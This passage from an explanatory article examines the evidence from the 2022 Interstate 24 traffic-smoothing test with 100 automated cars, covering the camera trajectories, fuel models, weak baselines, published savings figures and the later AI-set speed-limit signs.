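*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) gives the expected penetration rate as 1 to 3 percent, or 30 to 100 human-driven cars around each test car. Statements that the rate was above 2 percent are consistent with the average for all four lanes. By any of these counts, the rate was lower than in the simulations or on the ring road.

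### From video to trajectories

Most of the saving was supposed to come from how drivers behind the test cars and in the next lane responded, which the cars' own sensors could not measure. The consortium relied instead on I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 cameras on 40 roadside poles, each 110 to 135 feet tall, along 4.2 miles of the interstate. *I-24 MOTION* (2023) notes that no other site in the United States collected detailed trajectories of every vehicle over several miles, though sites in Germany and Japan had the same aim.

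To turn video into trajectories, software first finds each vehicle in the image, draws a three-dimensional box around it and assigns it to one of seven types, such as sedan, pickup or articulated lorry. It then tracks the vehicle from one camera's view to the next and converts the vehicle's place in the image into a position on the road. This conversion depends on exactly where each camera points, so the system recalibrates it every hour.

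Ten servers each process video from a group of neighbouring cameras, and the software does not follow vehicles from one server to the next, so a vehicle that drives the whole stretch leaves at least ten track fragments, and more if an overpass hides it. A second program gives each possible link between fragments a score, which is low when the two fit together well, and joins them using the set of links with the lowest total. A final step adjusts each path so that its speed and acceleration change smoothly and stay within what a vehicle can do.

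Each step can introduce errors. A wrong link joins the paths of two different vehicles, and the final smoothing can flatten real braking or leave false braking in place. The system was also new, as *Control of multi-agent systems* dates its completion to October 2022, a month before the test. Lee and colleagues say the administrators reprocessed the data several times to correct known errors. Only the administrators have access to the raw video, so outside researchers cannot check a doubtful trajectory against it. They can compare some trajectories with the test cars' GPS records, which, unlike the video, also show when the controller was on.

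On 16 November alone, the cameras logged 143,010 miles of driving by all traffic, equivalent to about 34,000 trips along the whole 4.2 miles. The test cars separately recorded the fleet's 22,752 miles over the whole week, including driving on road beyond the cameras.

### Estimating fuel use

Cameras cannot measure fuel, so the researchers calculated it from each vehicle's movement. An energy model is a formula that estimates fuel use from speed, acceleration and road slope. Lee and colleagues used this form:

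$$f(v,a,\theta)=\max\{\beta,\; C(v)+P(v)\,a+Q(v)\,a_+^2+Z(v)\,\theta\}$$

The result $f$ is the rate of fuel use, for example in grams per second. $C(v)$ covers idling, friction and air resistance at speed $v$. $P(v)$ adds fuel for acceleration $a$, $Q(v)$ adds more for hard acceleration, and $Z(v)$ accounts for the slope $\theta$. The quantity $a_+$ equals $a$ except during strong braking, when it stays at a lower limit that depends on speed. The constant $\beta$ keeps the estimate from falling below a minimum, which may be zero.

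The researchers derived such formulas for six kinds of vehicle, from a compact sedan to a heavy lorry, using Autonomie, a detailed vehicle simulator from Argonne National Laboratory. They then split the road and the morning into boxes 200 metres long and 10 seconds wide, and divided the total fuel used in each box by the total distance driven. Some tracking errors do not affect this ratio. If the cameras miss a tenth of the vehicles at random, fuel and distance both fall by a tenth and the ratio stays the same. Errors in acceleration do not cancel out.

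On flat roads, the formulas agreed with Autonomie to within 4 percent, but that compares one model with another. Carpio, Almatrudi and colleagues (2025), in *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data*, tested them on a Toyota RAV4 on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car can drive while standing still. A driver followed three standard speed patterns while instruments recorded the fuel. The researchers adjusted Autonomie to match the RAV4, derived a new simplified formula from it and compared both with the measurements:

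| Driving pattern | Error in total fuel: Autonomie | Error in total fuel: formula | Average error at each moment: Autonomie | Average error at each moment: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady highway | 2.90% | 0.57% | 0.077 g/s | 0.090 g/s |
| Mixed speeds | 7.63% | 2.5% | 0.102 g/s | 0.119 g/s |
| Aggressive | 12.50% | 14.07% | 0.300 g/s | 0.270 g/s |

In the first two patterns, the formula's totals are better than those of the simulator it came from, even though its moment-to-moment estimates are worse. Its errors must partly cancel over a drive, which helps when measuring a whole morning's traffic but less when comparing short stretches of road.

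The larger concern is that the formula's error depends on how people drive. The formula is accurate for steady driving but 14 percent off for aggressive driving, and the controllers are meant to turn aggressive driving into steady driving. The error therefore doesn't cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, as a constant percentage error would. Ordinary stop-and-go traffic is probably less extreme than the aggressive test pattern, so the distortion should be smaller than 14 percent, but it still matters when the goal is a 10 percent saving. If the formula underestimates the fuel used in hard acceleration, it also underestimates the benefit of smoothing. The direction of the error is unclear, however, because Carpio and colleagues describe underestimates in one place and a slight tendency to overestimate in another.

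The dynamometer test also covered only one car model on a simulated flat road, so it did not check the formulas for lorries or the slope term. The stretch of interstate, however, includes a climb of about a kilometre where fuel use rises noticeably.

### Finding a baseline

The administrators of I-24 MOTION kept recordings of mornings without the test cars, which are the obvious baseline. But the system was new, so they had only a few weeks of recordings from before the test, and Thanksgiving fell in the week after it. The weather was also unusual, and the team had not expected ice on the cars so early in the season.

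The test also added about 160 cars an hour to a road that was already congested, an increase of roughly 2 percent. Before the test, Ameli and colleagues simulated the interstate with and without the fleet to make sure that 100 extra cars would not change traffic significantly even if they drove like everyone else. A comparison with ordinary mornings still has to allow for the added cars.

Another option is to compare mornings within the test week, such as Wednesday with Thursday, when the controllers were on about twice as much. Both mornings would then include the extra cars, but two mornings can easily differ by chance, and the software and the supply of traffic information also changed.

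Lee and colleagues also compared places and times within each morning when the controllers were on with those when they were off. A weakness of this comparison is that drivers decided when to use the system. They had been told to switch it on when it was safe, so some may have left it off in the worst traffic. Fuel use would then be higher where the controllers were off even if the controllers had no effect.

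A simulation could in principle show how traffic would have moved that same morning without the controllers. Ameli and colleagues' model reproduced measured speeds with a typical error of 13 percent in one scenario and 19 percent in another. That was accurate enough for planning routes, but not for detecting a 10 percent change in fuel use.

Switching the controllers on and off at random times would have been a stronger method, because neither the drivers nor the traffic would have determined when they were active. The central server could already disable experimental control in any car. But waves take time to form and clear, and the morning peak lasted only about two hours, so each day would have provided just a few separate periods to compare. A convincing result would probably have needed many more than five mornings, with the same software throughout.

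## What the test showed and how it was received

The researchers lacked a clean baseline, so they mostly compared vehicles near a controlled vehicle with those further away on the same morning. The results suggest that controlled vehicles calmed the traffic close behind them. None of the papers on the test estimates how much fuel the whole traffic stream saved, so nobody has shown that the experiment met its 10 percent goal.

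### One car and one wave

The most detailed result concerns a single Toyota RAV4. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Amaury Hayat and colleagues follow it through one wave on Wednesday 16 November, between 8:10 and 8:50 in the morning. The car drove in lane 3, the second from the right, and used handwritten formulas instead of a trained network, so the result is not evidence for RL. The program calculated three accelerations and applied the lowest:

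$$a=\min(a_{\text{safe}},\,a_{\text{target}},\,a_{\text{MPC}})$$

Here $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the limit that prevents a rear-end collision, and $a_{\text{target}}$ moves the car towards the speed that smooth traffic would hold. The program takes that speed from the Speed Planner or, when the connection fails, estimates it from the recent average speed of the car ahead. When the car ahead brakes, $a_{\text{MPC}}$ gives the gentlest braking that would still keep a safe distance if that car braked to a stop.

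The researchers measured the variance of speed across all the vehicles and moments in the wave. It was 19.6 m²/s² for vehicles up to 1,400 metres in front of the RAV4 and 9.4 m²/s² for vehicles up to 400 metres behind it, which is 52 percent lower. The standard deviation, which the ring-road researchers used, was 31 percent lower behind the RAV4 (3.1 metres per second, compared with 4.4 in front). The reductions on the ring were 50 to 81 percent.

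The effect faded with distance:

| Vehicles behind the RAV4, up to | Speed variance compared with 1,400 m in front | Speed variance compared with 200 m in front |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% | −74% |
| 400 m | −52% | −70% |
| 600 m | −52% | −69% |
| 800 m | −41% | −63% |
| 1,000 m | −22% | −51% |
| 1,200 m | −11% | −44% |
| 1,400 m | +5% | −34% |

The paper reports a reduction of about 50 percent behind the car, over 1.4 kilometres in its introduction but over 600 metres in its conclusion. Only the 600-metre distance is consistent with these figures.

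A wave can weaken on its own, so a difference between the cars ahead of the RAV4 and those behind it does not prove that the RAV4 caused it. As a check, Hayat and colleagues looked at lane 1, the far-left lane, where no test cars drove, over the same stretch and time. The wave continued through the whole area in that lane. This makes it more likely that the RAV4 was responsible, but the comparison was made by eye, and traffic in lane 1 may behave differently. Other test cars also used lane 3 that morning and may have affected either group of cars. The team did another run on Thursday, but the published analysis covers only Wednesday's wave and measures speeds, not fuel use.

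### Traffic behind the RL cars

Jang and colleagues studied the effect of the RL cars, which made up nearly all of the fleet. They used camera data from 7:00 to 9:00 on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday to measure how far each vehicle was behind the nearest controlled vehicle. They grouped the data by this distance in 50-metre steps, with more than 2.5 million data points in each group.

Vehicles close behind a controlled vehicle drove more slowly on average, varied their speed less, and burned fuel at a lower rate. All three measures rose with distance from the controlled vehicle. Jang and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of smoothing, but they call their findings preliminary and say they cannot know what would have happened without the controlled vehicles.

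The pattern could also arise if the controllers had no effect. On Friday a test car passed every 22 seconds on average. Cars 22 seconds apart are 220 metres apart in traffic moving at 10 metres per second, but 660 metres apart at 30 metres per second. A vehicle 500 metres behind the nearest test car is therefore more likely to be in fast traffic than one 100 metres behind. Not all test cars had their controllers switched on, which lengthens the distances, but the bias remains. Drivers could switch the system on and off, which may also distort the comparison.

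The fuel measure is also a problem because it is a rate over time, not distance. As an invented example, suppose vehicles near a controlled vehicle drive at 10 metres per second and burn 0.8 grams of fuel per second, while those further away drive at 12 metres per second and burn 0.9 grams. The nearby vehicles burn 11 percent less fuel per second but more per kilometre, 80 grams against 75. The published results do show slower driving near the controlled vehicles, so the fuel comparison needs a correction for speed.

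Another comparison partly avoids the problem by leaving out fast traffic. Jang and colleagues took Friday's data from 7:00 to 8:00, kept only speeds below 23 metres per second (about 51 miles per hour), and measured how widely speeds and accelerations were scattered:

$$D=\sigma_v^2\,\sigma_a^2-\sigma_{va}^2$$

Here $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_a^2$ are the variances of speed and acceleration, and $\sigma_{va}$ is their covariance. The result was 10.23 for vehicles up to 300 metres behind a controlled vehicle, 29 percent lower than the 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. This is consistent with the controllers smoothing traffic, but it can't be converted into a fuel saving, and the two groups may still have been in different traffic.

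If traffic showed the same pattern behind test cars whose controllers were off, at the same places, times and average speeds, the controllers could not be the cause. Lee and colleagues promised to release the data from the cars and the cameras, which would let outside researchers check this.

### Comparing the days

Jang and colleagues also compared whole mornings, although they considered this unsuitable for measuring energy savings. Their schedule shows how uneven the week was:

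| Day | Main fleet | Smaller trial | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 80+ cars on factory ACC | 5 cars with RL | Speed Planner not delivering proper targets |
| Tuesday | Off the road because of weather | 8 cars with RL | None listed |
| Wednesday | 80+ cars with RL | 10 cars with RL | Speed Planner offline for about 10 minutes |
| Thursday | 80+ cars with RL | 10 cars with a software fix | Speed Planner slow or not responding |
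| Friday | 100 cars with RL | None | None listed |

The analysis uses Tuesday as the baseline and treats it as free of automated cars, although eight cars were running the RL controller that day. Tuesday morning's speeds formed two distinct clusters, at around 10 and 30 metres per second, while Friday's clusters were less distinct. But Tuesday's bad weather may have changed how people drove. Friday's speeds are also described inconsistently, with a smaller spread than Monday's or Tuesday's in the text but a higher standard deviation in the caption to Friday's chart. These comparisons are weak evidence that the automated cars smoothed traffic.

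### The whole traffic stream

Lee and colleagues mapped the fuel that all vehicles burned per metre on Wednesday and Thursday. This is the right quantity for judging the 10 percent goal, but they did not estimate how much fuel the same traffic would have burned without the controllers. They write only that the controlled cars "may still have had some positive contribution" to energy efficiency, and give examples.

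One of these is a wave on Wednesday at about 7:00. It weakened as two controlled vehicles drove through it, grew as four test cars drove through with their controllers off, and weakened again when several more controlled vehicles arrived. This sequence is more persuasive than a single drop because the trend reversed twice, both times matching whether the cars' controllers were on. Still, the researchers chose this example after looking at the maps, and they do not report how often waves behaved differently.

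In another example, fuel use was high at about 8:25 on Wednesday between kilometres 5.0 and 6.5, where all the controllers were off. That stretch includes the hill between kilometres 5 and 6, where vehicles burn more fuel anyway. Drivers may also have switched off the controllers because traffic there was bad.

Thursday's map shows no comparably large area of high fuel use, and the controllers were on about twice as much that day. Lee and colleagues partly attribute this increase to cars receiving traffic information more reliably, but Jang and colleagues list a slow or unresponsive Speed Planner as Thursday's main fault. If both are right, the controllers may have been on for longer but with poor guidance about the traffic ahead, which makes it harder to credit the complete MegaController for the better traffic.

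In the remaining paper on the fleet, Nice and colleagues describe the hardware and software and state that they do not evaluate how well the control programs worked.

### Where the published percentages come from

Two percentages for fuel savings on the road have nevertheless circulated. One, 12 to 16 percent, appears in a table of earlier research by Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*. They credit it to the journal version of the paper by Jang and colleagues and classify it as field data from several vehicles, but they don't say which vehicles it covers or what the comparison was. The February 2024 preprint has no such figure in its road results. Its 12.67 percent improvement in fuel efficiency comes from a simulation in which 5 percent of vehicles were automated.

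The other figure, from a Berkeley AI Research blog post of 25 March 2025, is 15 to 20 percent savings near the controlled vehicles, not across all traffic on the interstate. The preprint has no matching percentage for this figure either. If the two figures come from comparing vehicles near a controlled vehicle with those farther away, as the preprint's analysis does, they have the same weaknesses as that analysis. Neither figure can be compared directly with the 10 percent goal.

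### The problem with large gaps

As the ring-road researchers had warned, other drivers may move into the gap in front of a smoothing car. The car then has to drop back to restore the gap, which slows everyone behind. Drivers may also follow too closely if they think the car is holding them up. Ji and colleagues note that smoothing can require gaps of up to 0.2 miles (about 320 metres), which is often impractical, and that earlier field experiments produced cut-ins and tailgating.

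Members of the team had already addressed this problem in *A Middle Way to Traffic Enlightenment* (2024), in which Nice, Gunter and colleagues argue that a controller also has to consider the danger of driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic. They propose driving at a speed between that of the traffic, which is too fast to damp a wave, and the recommended speed, which can be too slow for safety and comfort. They tested this approach on two cars in heavy congestion. The cars estimated the speed of nearby traffic with the factory sensors of a Toyota RAV4 and got the recommended speed from the interstate's electronic speed-limit signs.

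The 2022 fleet already had some protection against these problems. In the RL cars, limits on the speed setting provided it, which the designers had added after comments from drivers. For cars with direct acceleration control, Lee and colleagues describe a program that detects a cut-in and checks whether it is dangerous. If the cut-in is not dangerous, the program blends the new command with the previous one so that the car does not brake sharply. In one example, a vehicle moved in 65 metres ahead and the program softened the response for 2.9 seconds. This makes the ride smoother but does not stop other drivers from using the gap.

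### How much smoothing could save

Ji and colleagues tried to calculate how much a car could save if it kept its gap within a practical limit. All seven also co-wrote the consortium's main paper on the test, so this is not an outside assessment. They used recordings from Interstate 24 on weekday mornings from 17 May to 19 July 2024, leaving out holidays and some days with unusual disruption.

From average traffic speeds, they reconstructed more than 500,000 trips along the road. For each trip slower than 50 miles per hour on average, a computer then found a smoother way to make the same journey:

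$$\min_x\;\sum_k(v_k-\bar v)^2+\lambda R(x)
\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad 0\le x_{\text{ref},k}-x_k\le\delta$$

Here $v_k$ is the car's speed at each moment and $\bar v$ is its average speed for the trip. $R(x)$ penalises uneven acceleration, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. The condition on the right keeps the smoothed position $x_k$ behind the original position $x_{\text{ref},k}$, but by no more than $\delta$. Both versions of the trip start and end at the same places, times and speeds, so the car cannot save fuel by arriving later.

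With a limit of 0.1 miles (about 160 metres), the calculated cut in carbon dioxide for passenger cars was 9.80 to 14.08 percent, depending on the lane. In the US government emission model used here, a cut in carbon dioxide is equivalent to a fuel saving. Even a limit of 0.02 miles (32 metres) gave 6 to 11 percent, which partly answers the objection about large gaps. Lorries could save more, about 26 to 32 percent, because bringing a heavy vehicle back up to speed takes more energy.

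These percentages come from trips recorded 18 months after the 2022 test, not from the test itself. The computer smoothed each trip using the complete recording, whereas a real car has to predict the traffic ahead. No other driver in the calculation responds to the larger gap. The result applies to a car that follows the smoothed path, not to everyone on the road.

Ji and colleagues regard their estimate as conservative because drivers behind a smoothing car may save fuel too. But they found that smoothing helps least in the worst traffic. On a day when an incident closed several lanes, the average potential saving was only 2.5 percent, because a car cannot smooth a long, deep slowdown without leaving an enormous gap.

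The study also helps explain why the fuel savings from the ring experiment do not carry over to a motorway. Cars on the ring never exceeded 30 miles per hour and met about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as on a real road. Braking and accelerating that often wastes far more fuel per mile, which leaves more to save. The reported savings also depend on how they are calculated. Ji and colleagues list a 15 percent cut in carbon dioxide for the ring experiment, while the fuel readings in its best run fell by 43 percent.

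### Public claims and later citations

In November 2022, before the researchers had analysed the data, the consortium's co-leader Benjamin Seibold said in a Temple University announcement that the cars would "significantly reduce fuel consumption and fuel costs" for all vehicles on the road. His prediction was based on the ring-road experiment and simulations, and the published road results do not yet confirm it.

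The same announcement stated that one AI-equipped car could influence up to 20 others. By March 2023, Vanderbilt University's *Real World Research* (2023) was presenting this as a preliminary result of the experiment. The figure is plausible for some cars. The calming effect reached 600 metres behind the RAV4, and that length of one lane holds about 22 vehicles in traffic of 7,000 vehicles an hour moving at 30 miles per hour. But the RAV4 used handwritten rules, and no one has published a count of how many drivers the typical RL car influenced.

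Some press coverage overstated the evidence. Gastelu's article was headlined "AI-powered cruise control can stop 'phantom traffic jams' before they start", although Lee and colleagues had never expected so few cars to remove all the waves. The carmakers were more cautious, and Nissan had no plans yet to put the technology in a product.

Academic papers have mostly cited the test as an example of what is technically possible. *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (He, Laval and colleagues, 2025) includes the consortium's paper in its survey. Ji and colleagues cite the test as an example of research on traffic control, but for field evidence that smoothing reduces emissions, they cite a smaller experiment by other researchers on urban roads. They also write that the real-world potential of smoothing at scale "remains largely unquantified". The most specific criticisms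 of the test, about the missing comparison and the large gaps, have come from people who worked on it.

### Speed-limit signs on the same road

Reinforcement learning now has a longer-running use on Interstate 24, where it sets the limits on electronic speed-limit signs. Vanderbilt researchers launched the system along 17 miles of the interstate. It lowers the limit before drivers reach slow traffic, so that they brake earlier and more gently. The signs can reach every driver without equipment in the car, but they work only if enough drivers obey them.

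The variable speed limit system on I-24 uses multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several programs learn to work together, each setting the limit on its own part of the road. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit (VSL) System Using an AI-Based Algorithm on I-24* (2024) reports a 32.7 percent reduction in speed variation in a simulation, though the headline reads like a result from the road.

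CPS-VO, an online community for researchers who work on computer-controlled physical systems, published *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* after the system's first year of operation. The announcement reported 70 million control decisions and 55 million affected trips. These totals show how much the system operated, not how much it improved traffic. The announcement also gives "98% effectiveness, with minimal need for intervention", which probably refers to how rarely the programs' decisions needed correction rather than to any problems the signs prevented.

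*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) uses vehicle trajectories from I-24 MOTION, the cameras that recorded the 100 cars, to examine whether variable speed limit signs give drivers a useful warning before they reach congestion. The signs operate all year, so researchers can study them over far more mornings than the five in the 2022 test.
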